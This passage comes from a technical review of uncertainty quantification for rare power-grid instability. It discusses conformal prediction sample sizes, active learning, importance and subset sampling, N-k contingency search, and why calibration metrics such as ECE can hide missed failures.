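The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. They only have one, and its true miss rate may be higher. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that if the scores have no ties, the miss rate varies across calibration sets according to this distribution:

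miss rate ~ Beta(r + 1, m − r)

Here m is the number of calibration failures, and r is the number of those failures whose scores lie above the threshold. With m = 19 and a 5% target, r = 0, and the chance that the true miss rate exceeds e is (1 − e)^19. The true miss rate therefore has a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 10% chance of exceeding 11.4%.

Engineers who want to be 90% sure of meeting the target with the one set they have need more than twice as many failures. The last column shows how many random states they would have to simulate to find that many, assuming that 0.5% of states are unstable:

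| Target miss rate | Failures needed to meet it on average | Failures needed to be 90% sure | Random states to simulate for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 9,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 46,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 460,400 |

These counts apply when the worst failure sets the threshold. Engineers who want to ignore one outlier need 39 failures instead of 19 for a 5% target.

O'Sullivan and colleagues derive the distribution from scenario optimization, a method that control engineers already use to make decisions under uncertainty. The engineer samples m scenarios, finds the best decision that satisfies the constraints in all of them, and bounds the probability that this decision violates the constraints in a new scenario. Choosing a conformal threshold is the simplest problem of this type, with one variable and one constraint per score. If a convex problem has d variables, the expected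 probability of a violation is at most d/(m + 1). To keep this bound at 5% or less, an engineer needs 19 scenarios to choose a single threshold, but 199 to tune ten generator outputs at once.

### No guarantee for an individual state

An operator wants a guarantee for tonight's operating state rather than an average over all states or all failures. Barber and colleagues explain why no method can provide one without further assumptions. In their example, a doctor predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

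Suppose a surrogate uses continuous inputs to predict a range for the critical clearing time. The calibration set will almost never contain exactly the same voltages and flows as a new state. Without an assumption such as smoothness, the clearing time could drop suddenly at that state. A method that guarantees coverage at every individual state, for every possible data distribution, must therefore give ranges of infinite average length at almost every state.

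Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. They prove that no method can meet it with much narrower ranges than those produced by simply requiring 99.5% coverage overall.

The result is less restrictive if engineers define the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction to cover groups of similar cases, such as all patients within some distance of each other. On a grid, engineers could calibrate separately for evenings with heavy exports, but they would need at least 19 failures from such evenings for a 5% target. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control (2025)* lists compromises that researchers have proposed since, including one that assumes the scores follow a mixture distribution.

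Grid engineers can often justify some smoothness, but they have least reason to assume it near a collapse.

The problem is worst for rare kinds of failure. Suppose 4% of failures are overvoltage cascades. A sample of 19 failures has a 46% chance of containing no cascades (0.96^19). A model could also miss every cascade and still keep its overall miss rate below 5%.

### Borrowing from better-known classes

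*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification (2025)* notes that when each class has its own threshold, the thresholds for classes with few examples are very noisy and often produce overly large prediction sets. One remedy is to group classes with similar scores and give each group a shared threshold. However, a class with too few examples to join a group gets the threshold calculated from all the data, which missed every failure in the invented example.

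Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, address the extreme case of a class with no calibration examples. A network's last layer holds a list of weights for each class, and classes with similar weights are easier to confuse. The researchers use the size of a class's weights and their distance from other classes' weights to predict how far the class's threshold should differ from the shared one. They fit this relationship on classes that have calibration examples, then apply it to classes that have none.

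One study tested its method on ImageNet after deleting all calibration examples for 300 of the 1,000 classes. It aimed to raise coverage for the worst-covered of those 300 classes without increasing the average size of the prediction sets. The method raised that coverage by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0), compared with 14.0 points for an ideal correction that used the test labels. Of eight existing methods, two gave all 300 classes an infinite threshold, and the other six produced no detectable gain.

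The improvement is modest. In one run, coverage of the worst class rose from 65.8% to 69.1%, still far below the 90% target. The researchers also had to shrink the predicted corrections to about a tenth of their size, because at full size a bad prediction for one class could ruin the result. The benefit disappeared at a target error rate of 1%, which is closer to what a grid would need.

The deleted classes also had plenty of training examples, so their weights were well learned. When the researchers altered the weights to resemble those of truly rare classes, worst-class coverage fell by 1.4 points instead of rising. Octadion and colleagues state that no procedure can guarantee coverage for a class that has no calibration examples.

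A grid engineer could try something similar by treating instability after each fault as a separate class. Faults with many known failures might then help set the threshold for a nearby fault with few. This seems worth testing, but no guarantee would cover the fault with few failures, so only experiments could show whether the method helps there.

### Controlling the cost of errors

So far every missed failure has counted the same, whether it would disconnect one town or half a country. Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no error with a loss that can take any value from 0 up to a maximum β. It chooses the smallest prediction set for which:

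n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration examples) + β/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α, provided the data are exchangeable and the loss never rises as the set grows. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the minimum number of examples is the same as before.

Suppose the loss is the share of demand that a missed failure would disconnect, and engineers want it to average at most 1% over all failures. They need at least β/α − 1 calibration failures, where β is the largest possible loss and α is the target average. That is 19 failures if none could disconnect more than 20% of demand, and 99 if one could disconnect all of it. Engineers can rely on the smaller number only if they know the 20% limit holds, which is hard to know in advance.

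*Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (Stratigakos, Wen et al., 2026) applies the idea to reserves, the spare generating capacity that covers forecast errors. The method uses robust optimization to find, 15 minutes ahead, the cheapest generation schedule that works for every wind output in a prediction set. The standard approach makes the set large enough to contain the actual output, say, 95% of the time. But a schedule often works for outputs outside the set too, so this buys more reserve than necessary. Stratigakos and colleagues instead choose the set's size by checking how often the resulting schedule would have violated a reserve or line limit.

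They trained the wind model on 5,000 periods from early 2020, calibrated it on the next 1,500 and tested it on 4,500 later ones. With a 5% tolerance, their rule accepts a set size if at most 74 of the 1,500 calibration periods have a violation. They tried tolerances from 5% to 30% on two networks, one with five buses and two wind farms and the other with 73 buses and four wind farms.

Schedules from the standard approach met the limits 11.5 percentage points more often than the target on the small network and 13.5 points more often on the large one. With decision-calibrated sets, the excess was 3.2 and 3.1 points. On the large network, the cheapest standard schedule cost about $2,900 to $5,000 more than the cheapest decision-calibrated one, depending on the tolerance.

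These savings come with a weaker guarantee. Changing the set changes the schedule, so a larger set can occasionally cause a violation where a smaller one didn't. Stratigakos and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee therefore doesn't apply to their loss. One of the four set shapes they tried fell short of the target on the large network, by an average of 1.8 points at tolerances of 5% to 15%.

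The violations in this study are also common compared with the failures discussed so far. A 5% tolerance allows violations in about five of the 96 quarter-hours in a day. With a 0.1% tolerance, the same 1,500 calibration periods would be barely enough, because the rule would accept a set size only if none of those periods had a violation.

### When the grid changes

Exchangeability fails if future states differ systematically from the calibration states, and coverage can then fall far below its target. Octadion and colleagues calibrated on normal photographs with a 90% target and tested on photographs with severely reduced contrast. Coverage fell to 5.3%, and about three quarters of the photographs got an empty prediction set.

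Several extensions can restore coverage, but each needs extra information:

| What changes | Remedy | What engineers must know |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of operating states, but not the outcome for a given state | Give more weight to calibration states that have become more common | How much more or less common each kind of state is now |
| The base rate, but not what failures look like | Reweight the classes, or calibrate on failures alone | The new base rate, if they reweight |
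| Anything, over time | Tighten or relax the threshold after each observed error | The true outcomes, soon after the predictions |

Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is a problem when failures are few. Suppose two of 20 calibration failures come from evenings with heavy exports, and the share of failures from such evenings rises from 10% to 30%. Those two failures get a weight of 3 each, and the other 18 get 0.78 each. By a standard rule of thumb, the 20 weighted failures provide about as much information as 14 unweighted ones. If none of the 20 came from such an evening, no weights could correct for the change.

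Adjusting the threshold over time seems to need the fewest assumptions, but it requires feedback on whether the model was right, which a grid rarely provides. Operators would usually have to simulate cases afterwards to get it, a form of auditing discussed later. If 0.5% of states are unstable and the model misses 5% of those, they would find on average only one miss in every 4,000 random states they checked.

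None of these remedies corrects errors in the simulator, so a 5% guarantee covers only the states that the simulator labels as failures.

In *Adaptive Robust Optimization with Data-Driven Uncertainty for Enhancing Distribution System Resilience*, Chen, Zhu and Sioshansi (2025) used conformal ranges for storm outages to decide where Massachusetts should bury its power lines. They had very few real failures to work with, because their data covered only 14 counties and three snowstorms within 15 days in 2018. They fitted the ranges on the first two storms and tested them on the third.

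Ordinary conformal ranges with a 90% target covered 90.9% of the county outcomes. A version that widens the range where the model expects larger errors covered only 81.8%, even though its ranges were more than four times as wide on average. One or two counties could account for that gap. These results are also weak evidence for the guarantee, because counties hit by the same storm are not independent examples and the third storm was notably milder than the others.

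The plan based on the wide ranges also did worse in the third storm than a simpler plan based on average outages. Its losses, measured as outage time weighted by customers, were 19.4 million, compared with 1.5 million for the simpler plan. Under the worst outages within the ranges, its losses were only about 4% lower than the simpler plan's. Chen and colleagues respond that one mild storm can't show the method's long-term benefits.

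One study had only two past statewide outage totals, one per storm, so it dropped the conformal range and used their average plus or minus one standard deviation. A conformal range with a 90% target would have required at least nine storms that the model had not trained on.

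## Can the missing failures be found by simulation?

Instead of waiting for real failures, engineers can draw operating states at random, simulate a fault in each and keep the states that become unstable. This takes many simulations because most of the states drawn are stable. In the invented example, 200 of the 99,700 states the model doesn't flag are unstable, so engineers would have to simulate about 500 randomly chosen unflagged states for each unstable one they find.

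### The cost of random sampling

Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws states at random from an assumed distribution of operating conditions and takes the share that fail as the estimated probability of failure. If the true probability is p and engineers run n simulations, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is:

relative error = √( (1 − p) / (n p) )

In n runs with failure probability p, the expected number of failures is np. For rare events, the relative error of the estimated probability is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. At 0.2 seconds of processor time per run, a 1% event requires 9,900 runs, or 33 minutes, and a 0.01% event requires 999,900 runs, or about 56 hours. These times are for a single fault on a small network.

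*Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux, 2025) cites an assessment of the French grid that simulated 1,980 contingencies in each of 9,870 states. The nearly 20 million runs took 23 hours on 10,000 processor cores.

### Letting the model choose the next simulation

Active learning reduces the number of simulations needed by using the current model to choose which state to simulate next. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (Liu, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies it to rare instability. "Kriging" is another name for the Gaussian process method described earlier.

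They first draw a pool of 100,000 operating states without simulating them, which costs almost nothing. They then simulate 50 states and record each one's stability margin, which is the critical clearing time minus the time that the protection equipment takes to clear the fault. A Gaussian process fitted to those 50 margins predicts a margin μ, with standard deviation σ, for every state in the pool. The researchers compute

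U = |μ| / σ

for each state, simulate the ten states with the lowest U, and refit the model. They repeat this until the last five estimates of the overall probability of instability differ by no more than 2%, or until they reach 40 rounds.

A low U means that the model could easily be wrong about whether the state is stable. If its normal distribution is right, three states might compare like this:

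| Predicted margin | Standard deviation | U | Chance that the state is actually unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 10 ms | 4 | 0.003% |
| 60 ms | 50 ms | 1.2 | 12% |
| 5 ms | 5 ms | 1 | 16% |

The method would simulate the third state first because it is close to the boundary. It would simulate the second state next because the model has little data near it, even though that state has the largest predicted margin.

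If 0.41% of states are unstable, a random sample of 50 states has about an 81% chance of including only stable ones. The method can still make progress with such a sample, because margins that shrink from 80 to 20 milliseconds as wind output falls show where to look, while the labels "stable" and "unstable" do not. Liu and colleagues also tested an active-learning method that uses a random forest and picks the states whose class is most uncertain. If all its training states are stable, every tree predicts "stable" everywhere, so the forest gives no indication of where to simulate next.

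To check the results, the researchers simulated all 100,000 states for each fault. The table shows detection rates for the six faults that left fewer than 1% of states unstable:

| Network | Unstable states | Simulations used by active Gaussian process | Active Gaussian process | Active random forest | Ordinary Gaussian process, 500 simulations | Neural network, 5,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
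| 59 buses | 0.41% | 440 | 79.3% | 42.8% | 10.2% | 58.6% |
| 59 buses | 0.57% | 330 | 74.0% | 35.5% | 14.6% | 67.8% |
| 240 buses | 0.08% | 190 | 100.0% | 42.7% | 11.0% | 82.9% |
| 240 buses | 0.29% | 380 | 91.6% | 77.6% | 41.6% | 66.4% |
| 240 buses | 0.70% | 280 | 98.3% | 63.2% | 71.0% | 82.0% |
| 240 buses | 0.97% | 310 | 90.3% | 65.8% | 0.0% | 56.1% |

The active Gaussian process also raised few false alarms, with a false discovery rate of at most 15.1% across these faults. The 440 simulations in the first row took about 23 minutes including model fitting, while simulating all 100,000 states at 2.5 seconds each would take 69 hours. For a fault that left 29% of states unstable, every method detected about 90% or more of the unstable states, so choosing the simulations carefully matters most when failures are rare.

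These detection rates include unstable states that the method had already simulated, because the test used the same pool from which it picked its simulations. For the rarest fault, the pool held about 80 unstable states, and the method simulated 140 states, probably many of them near the boundary. The 100% result is good evidence that the method can search a pool, but weaker evidence that its model would recognize new unstable states.

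The pool must also be large enough to contain failures. One fault left 1.23% of states unstable, so a pool of 1,000 states would hold about a dozen unstable ones. For that fault, cutting the pool from 100,000 states to 1,000 reduced detection from 90.3% to 67.2%.

### The right probability with the wrong states

A model can estimate the overall probability of instability well and still miss many individual unstable states. For the fault in the first row of the table, a neural network trained on 500 simulations detected 244 of the 410 unstable states in the pool (59.4%), and about 187 of its 430 or so alarms were false (43.4%). The false alarms roughly offset the 166 failures it missed, so its estimate of the overall probability was about 0.43%, close to the true 0.41%. A planner could use this model to estimate how often the grid would be insecure, but it makes too many errors on individual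 states for an operator to use it to check whether tonight's state is secure.

The stopping rule of the active Gaussian process has a similar weakness because it checks only the overall probability. For the second fault in the table, the estimate settled after 330 simulations, when the model was still missing 26% of the unstable states. For the first fault, the method reached its limit of 40 rounds before the estimate settled. When Liu and colleagues removed both stopping conditions, detection for these two faults took around 70 rounds, or roughly 740 simulations, to exceed 90% with fewer than 5% false alarms. They suspect that the unstable region has a more complicated shape for these faults. Engineers can't easily measure that shape in advance, so they can't know how many simulations will be enough.

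### Sampling dangerous states more often

Importance sampling draws dangerous states more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability density of a state x in the assumed distribution, and q(x) its density in the distribution that engineers sample from. Each failure then counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

Suppose very heavy exports occur in 1% of states, and a fault causes instability in 5% of those states and in no others. The true probability of instability is 0.05%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would produce an average of 0.5 failures. If engineers simulate very heavy exports in half of the runs, they find about 25 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.05%.

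Engineers often don't know which states are dangerous. The cross-entropy method searches for them by repeatedly sampling a batch of states and shifting the sampling distribution toward those closest to failure. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* describes how to guide this search with instantons, the most probable routes to extreme outcomes such as blackouts.

Failures may also occur where the engineers aren't looking. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) proves that missing a failure region can produce an estimate that is far too low but has a small reported error. Its theorem uses a normally distributed input with failures at both extremes. To apply this to a grid, suppose the grid becomes unstable if wind output is more than four standard deviations above its forecast or more than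 three below it. The true probability of instability is 0.138%, nearly all of it from low wind.

Engineers who know only about the high-wind failures might centre their sampling four standard deviations above the forecast. Each sample then has roughly a one in a trillion chance of landing in the low-wind region. After 1,000 runs, they would estimate a failure probability of about 0.0032%, with a reported relative error of about 7%. The true probability is 44 times higher.

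Importance sampling is unbiased, so the average estimate over infinitely many repetitions would be correct. But almost every repetition gives the same low estimate, and the rare one that includes a low-wind failure gives a probability far above 100% because the weight p(x)/q(x) is so large. The reported error is calculated only from the samples drawn, so engineers can't use it to detect the missing region.

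Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound instead. They train a classifier to draw a boundary that encloses every failure and perhaps some safe states, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the enclosed region. The result may be too high but shouldn't be too low. Their guarantee requires that any state more extreme than a failure also be a failure, which can be false on a grid. For example, the region with one long line could be unstable with no wind and with very high wind but stable in between. Engineers would at least have to treat low and high wind separately.

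### Approaching failure in stages

Subset simulation breaks one rare event into several more common ones. Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, tested it on a nine-bus network with three uncertain loads and two wind farms. They simulated 1,000 random states and kept the 100 with the smallest stability margins. They then started a random walk from each of these, accepting only states within the worst 10%, which gave them 1,000 such states.

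Repeating the process reached the worst 1% and then the worst 0.1%, where about 49% of the states were unstable. The estimated probability of instability was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.49, or about 0.049%, after 3,700 simulations.

The researchers ran the procedure 100 times and compared it with 100 plain Monte Carlo estimates that also used 3,700 simulations each:

| | Subset simulation | Plain Monte Carlo |
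|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.049% | 0.044% |
| Relative spread of the estimates | 33% | 69% |
| Lowest estimate | 0.0175% | 0 |
| Average number of unstable states found | 489 | 1.6 |

A benchmark of 100,000 simulations gave a failure probability of 0.048%. Plain Monte Carlo found no failures in 22 of its 100 attempts, and an engineer who made only one of those 22 attempts would have concluded that the grid was safe. The worst attempt with subset simulation still gave about a third of the benchmark value.

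The unstable states also showed that low demand at one bus contributed most to the instability. Engineers who simulated only peak-demand hours would probably have missed this effect.

The 489 unstable states contain less information than 489 independent ones, because the random walks make neighbouring samples similar. If all 100 starting points lie near one kind of failure, later stages will mostly explore that kind. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples in each stage can make the estimate substantially inaccurate. Arief and colleagues knew of no proof that subset simulation remains efficient once one accounts for the random walks. They also warn that an underestimate can go undetected.

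### Searching for failures without estimating their probability

Adaptive stress testing looks for likely ways to make a system fail. A reinforcement-learning program chooses disturbances step by step, with a reward for reaching a failure and a penalty for improbable disturbances. On a power grid, it might choose a sequence of demand changes and line outages. The output is a set of plausible routes to failure, which engineers can study or add to the training data. Arief and colleagues consider such searches easier to apply than formal verification but less rigorous. A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on how many remain.

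Failures are even scarcer for developers of self-driving cars. Arief and colleagues use a figure of about 1.5 accidents per 100 million miles for human drivers, and at that rate ordinary test driving would take tens of millions of miles to produce one accident. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations for a test car. According to Mcity, a vehicle-testing centre at the University of Michigan, the team removed long stretches of normal behaviour from the training data and kept moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. They tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks with simulated traffic around it, and the method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

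This gain is impressive, but it may be hard to repeat on a grid because it depends on knowing which moments are safe to discard. A car that brakes hard or runs a red light is easy to recognize as dangerous, but an operating state that a fault would make unstable can look ordinary. A rule that reliably separated such states from safe ones would already do most of what the surrogate model is meant to do.

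### How much random sampling to keep

Sabot and colleagues argue that plain random sampling is the most efficient way to avoid missing dangerous scenarios when engineers don't know where the failures are. If N random runs produce no failure, the probability of failure per run is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because a higher probability would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of sets of N runs.

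The usual formula for the standard error ignores losses that haven't appeared in the simulations. Suppose a fault occurs once every ten years, and engineers simulate it in 300 random states without any loss of supply. Every recorded loss is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, and engineers relying on it would stop simulating. But the probability that the fault causes a loss could still be as high as 1%. If the worst outcome is a blackout costing €500 million, the figure Sabot and colleagues use for their test network, the expected cost could be as high as €0.5 million a year.

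They therefore add a second term to the standard error:

standard error ≤ f × √( s²/N + 3b²/N² )

Here f is how often the fault occurs, s² is the variance of the simulated losses, and b is the gap between the worst possible loss and the average simulated loss. The first term measures how much the estimate would change with a new set of random runs. The second measures how much the runs may have missed. Importance sampling reduces the first but doesn't necessarily reduce the second, so the researchers recommend it only when the first is larger. They apply the same test before using a machine-learning model to replace simulations.

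The test on a 73-bus network covered 708 severe contingencies in about 157,000 runs. Only about 3% of the scenarios led to any loss of supply. For most contingencies the coverage term was larger, so random sampling was the better choice. For the total risk across all contingencies, the coverage term became smaller after about 8,000 runs, because random sampling is unlikely to miss dangerous states for every contingency at once. But engineers usually fix problems one contingency at a time, and ten contingencies accounted for more than 40% of the risk.

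The researchers also tried skipping scenarios that quick stability formulas rated as safe. This nearly halved the computing time and missed 4% of the total risk. A less cautious setting made the assessment about 3.5 times faster but missed 16.6%.

Their advice seems to conflict with the good results of active learning. Fifty initial simulations without a failure show only that the probability of instability is below about 6%. The active Gaussian process can do better because it uses margins, which provide more information than whether a state failed. This works if margins shrink gradually toward an unstable region. If a separate unstable region begins with an abrupt drop in margin, the nearby stable states would not lead the method to it.

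Engineers can combine the two approaches by running some of their simulations on random states. If 3,000 random states contain no failure that the model missed, engineers can be 95% confident that missed failures make up less than about 0.1% of all states. This check takes many times as many simulations as the active learner used. The model could also still miss about a quarter of the unstable states for a fault like the first one in the table, where 0.41% of states are unstable.

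Randomly sampled failures are also suitable for conformal calibration. Failures chosen by active learning tend to lie near the boundary, so a threshold based on them would have no guarantee for failures in general.

A single simulation doesn't always show what a fault would do. In 834 of the 4,329 scenarios with consequences, Sabot and colleagues expected small differences in protection equipment to change the sequence of disconnections. They simulated each of those scenarios five times with slightly different protection settings, and the final losses varied in 408 of the 834.

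### Searching combinations of outages

Failures can also result from combinations of lost components. The loss of k components at once is called an N-k contingency. A grid with 1,000 components has about 166 million possible contingencies with k = 3, too many to check one by one. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (Mai, Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes a model trained to propose severe contingencies for the current operating state.

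The researchers first train a neural network on power flow results for the intact grid and for single outages. This network then scores random combinations of outages, and the researchers run power flow calculations on the highest-scoring ones. They use the results to train a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a pattern of outages remains. The operator uses the model to generate B combinations and checks each with a power flow calculation.

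The number of checks depends on a miss tolerance δ chosen by the operator:

B ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

Here p is a cautious estimate of the probability that a generated combination is severe, based on tests over many operating states. If the operator accepts a miss tolerance of 1%, they need 90 checks when p is 5% and 919 when p is 0.5%.

This tolerance limits the probability of finding no severe combination at all, not the share of severe combinations missed. If a grid state has 200 severe combinations and the operator finds one, the search succeeds by this standard even though it missed 199. The formula also assumes that the generated combinations are independent and that p still applies to the current operating state. The second assumption may fail in an unusual state, which is probably when an operator would most want to run the search.

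Mai and colleagues tested the method on four standard networks with 14 to 118 buses. They measured severity with an index that combines the largest change in line flow with the largest voltage deviation. On the largest network, they generated 200 combinations for each operating state, and the average severity was about 310, compared with about 130 for random combinations.

These averages leave out the about 13% of generated combinations for which the power flow calculation found no solution, although the researchers elsewhere treat such cases as severe. In the tests, the model finds severe combinations much more often than chance, but the tests don't measure what share of all the severe ones it finds. The first neural network learns only from the intact grid and single outages, so it may give a low score to two outages that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The diffusion model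 would then never train on that combination. The power flow calculations also don't test whether generators would stay in step after the outages.

### Failures outside the simulation

All of these methods can find only failures that the simulator can produce from the assumed inputs. For their 59-bus network, Liu and colleagues gave each load a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5%. A single load 20% above its usual level is then about a 1 in 32,000 event, and a heat wave that raised all 17 loads by that much would almost never appear in a pool of 100,000 states. For the 240-bus network, they treated only wind and solar output as uncertain, using a year of real data, so their search could not find instability that occurs only at unusual levels of demand.

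Simulated risk estimates also depend on assumptions about faults. Sabot and colleagues assume that line faults are equally likely in all weather, because they lack the data to do better. They also leave out protection equipment that disconnects healthy components by mistake, though they note that this could add significantly to the risk. Their fault rate of 2.5 per 100 km of line per year comes from France. A study of Finland's 400 kV lines reports a rate of 0.27, and using it would cut their risk estimate to about a ninth.

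Engineers can partly protect against a poor choice of input distribution by sampling from a wide one. If they later get better probabilities, they can reweight the simulations instead of rerunning them. Neither step helps with mechanisms that the simulator leaves out or that the stability margin doesn't measure, such as the overvoltage cascade in Spain.

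## How can uncertainty estimates be tested and reported when the test data hold few failures?

Engineers test a model by comparing its predicted probabilities with known outcomes for states it didn't train on. Most standard scores are averages over all those states. If 99.5% of the states are stable, a model can get an excellent score and still miss many of the failures.

### Standard scores for probabilities

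The most common score is the expected calibration error (ECE). *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) computes it by sorting predictions into ten equal bins, for probabilities from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. It then takes a weighted average of the gaps between prediction and outcome:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed failure rate − average predicted probability|

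The invented model uses only two of the bins:

| Bin | States | Average predicted probability | Observed failure rate | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 99,700 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.00100 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 300 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.00003 |

The total is about 0.001, which looks excellent. But the model missed 40% of the failures, and it was 99.9% confident each time.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with predicted probability on one axis and observed rate on the other. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point lies on the diagonal. The invented model's two points would be too close to the diagonal for a reader to see the gap.

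Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022) explain why the number is so small in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, where they prove that if a classifier is almost always overconfident, its ECE is at most one minus its accuracy. A model that predicts "stable" for every state with complete certainty, and is wrong for 0.5% of them, has an ECE of 0.005. A model that gives every state a 0.005 probability of instability has an ECE of zero, even though it can't distinguish failures from stable states.

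ECE is still useful for finding the inflated probabilities that rebalancing produces. But *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls it "the most criticised metric" and warns that it varies widely when bins hold few predictions. The review suggests that the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, may suit safety applications. For the invented model, however, the largest gap is 0.01 and comes from the 300 correct alarms, so an engineer who relied on this metric would investigate the wrong bin.

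Drawing a separate reliability diagram for each class can reveal problems that a combined result could hide. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Reliable Rare Category Analysis on Graphs via Individual Calibration* for a neural network that classified members of a collaboration network. The model was overconfident about the rare class and underconfident about the common one. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant, improved calibration for the common class but worsened it for the rare class.

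Two other scores measure the error of each prediction separately. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a stable state. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the predicted probability of the outcome that occurred. Unlike ECE, both are proper scores, meaning a model's expected score is best when its predicted probabilities are the true ones.

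Log loss is more sensitive than the Brier score to extreme confidence. A missed failure with a predicted probability of 0.001 adds 0.998 to the Brier total and 6.9 to the log loss total. At a predicted probability of one in a million, the Brier contribution would barely change, while the log loss contribution would double to 13.8.

Neither score measures how useful a model would be to an operator for screening. A model would be perfectly calibrated if it gave a probability of 0.1 to 5,000 states, including all 500 failures, and zero to the rest.

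| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | States to simulate to find every failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.015 | 99,700 besides its alarms |
| Constant 0.005 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.031 | 100,000 |
| Cautious model | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.016 | 5,000 |

Lower is better for all three scores. The Brier score and log loss correctly rank the constant model last. But they also rank the invented model ahead of the cautious one, even though an operator could use the cautious model to find every failure in about 17 minutes of processor time.

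### Measures that reveal missed failures

The detection rate at the alarm threshold operators will use is the most important number to report. Machine-learning papers call this rate recall and usually pair it with precision, the share of alarms that are correct (one minus the false discovery rate). At a threshold of 0.05, the invented model has 60% recall and 100% precision, while the cautious model has 100% recall and 10% precision.

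Operators also need to know the risk that remains when the model raises no alarm. For the invented model, that risk is about one in 500, compared with one in 200 without any model, so the absence of an alarm reduces the risk by only about 60%.

Averaging the model's error over the true failures alone also reveals the problem. The invented model gives these failures an average probability of 0.59, so its average error on them is 0.41, compared with 0.001 on stable states. However, engineers shouldn't use this check to choose between models, because the cautious model's error on failures is higher, at 0.9.

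Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If a model detects a share d of failures and raises false alarms for a share f of stable states, then at base rate τ:

precision = dτ / (dτ + f(1 − τ))

A model that detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms for 1% of stable states has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half failures. Its precision falls to 31% at a failure base rate of 0.5%, and to 8% at 0.1%. Anyone who reports precision from a balanced simulation database should therefore convert it to the operating base rate.

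The area under the ROC curve is a popular summary that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stable state. It doesn't change with the base rate, so it can be very high even when most alarms would be false. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that it can mislead when classes are strongly imbalanced and that researchers therefore also use precision-recall curves.

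Better calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested this with photographs and found that most calibration methods didn't help or made the separation worse. With ordinary training, one network on CIFAR-10 gave a correct prediction more confidence than a wrong one 91% of the time. Label smoothing, which trains a network toward slightly less than full certainty, reduced this to 82%. Engineers who plan to send low-confidence cases to a simulation should test this separation directly.

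Any overall detection rate can also hide a type of failure that the model always misses. Suppose the invented training set contained three failures, all with heavy exports, and the 500 failures on the whole grid break down like this:

| Conditions | Failures | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy exports | 290 | 285 | 98% |
| Heavy imports with little wind | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| A line out for maintenance | 60 | 0 | 0% |

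The overall rate of 60% doesn't describe any of these conditions. An operator could reasonably rely on the model during heavy exports and ignore it whenever a line is out for maintenance.

Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within a model's prediction sets or ranges, needs the same breakdown. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* tested ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target on several sets of molecules. Coverage for the rarer class was 89.4% when that class made up 46% of the data, but 4.2% when it made up 8%.

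In *A Mean Variance Estimation Model for Predicting Total Load Shedding*, Georgiou, Paphitis and colleagues trained five neural networks to predict how much demand a 39-bus power grid would lose in a cascade of failures. They used conformal prediction to put a range around each prediction. The ranges contained the true value in 95.3% of test cases and were almost three times as wide at peak demand as at 60% of peak.

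But the researchers don't report coverage separately for the most extreme cases, in which the grid loses four to 16 components at once. These make up about 3.5% of the scenarios. The ranges miss 4.7% of outcomes overall, so they could miss every extreme case and still achieve the reported average, though nothing suggests that they do.

### How many failures a test needs

Suppose a model detects 18 of the 20 failures in its test set. Its measured detection rate is 90%, but with so few failures, the exact 95% binomial interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A model whose true detection rate was at the lower limit would have a 2.5% chance of detecting 18 or more of the 20, and one at the upper limit would have a 2.5% chance of detecting 18 or fewer.

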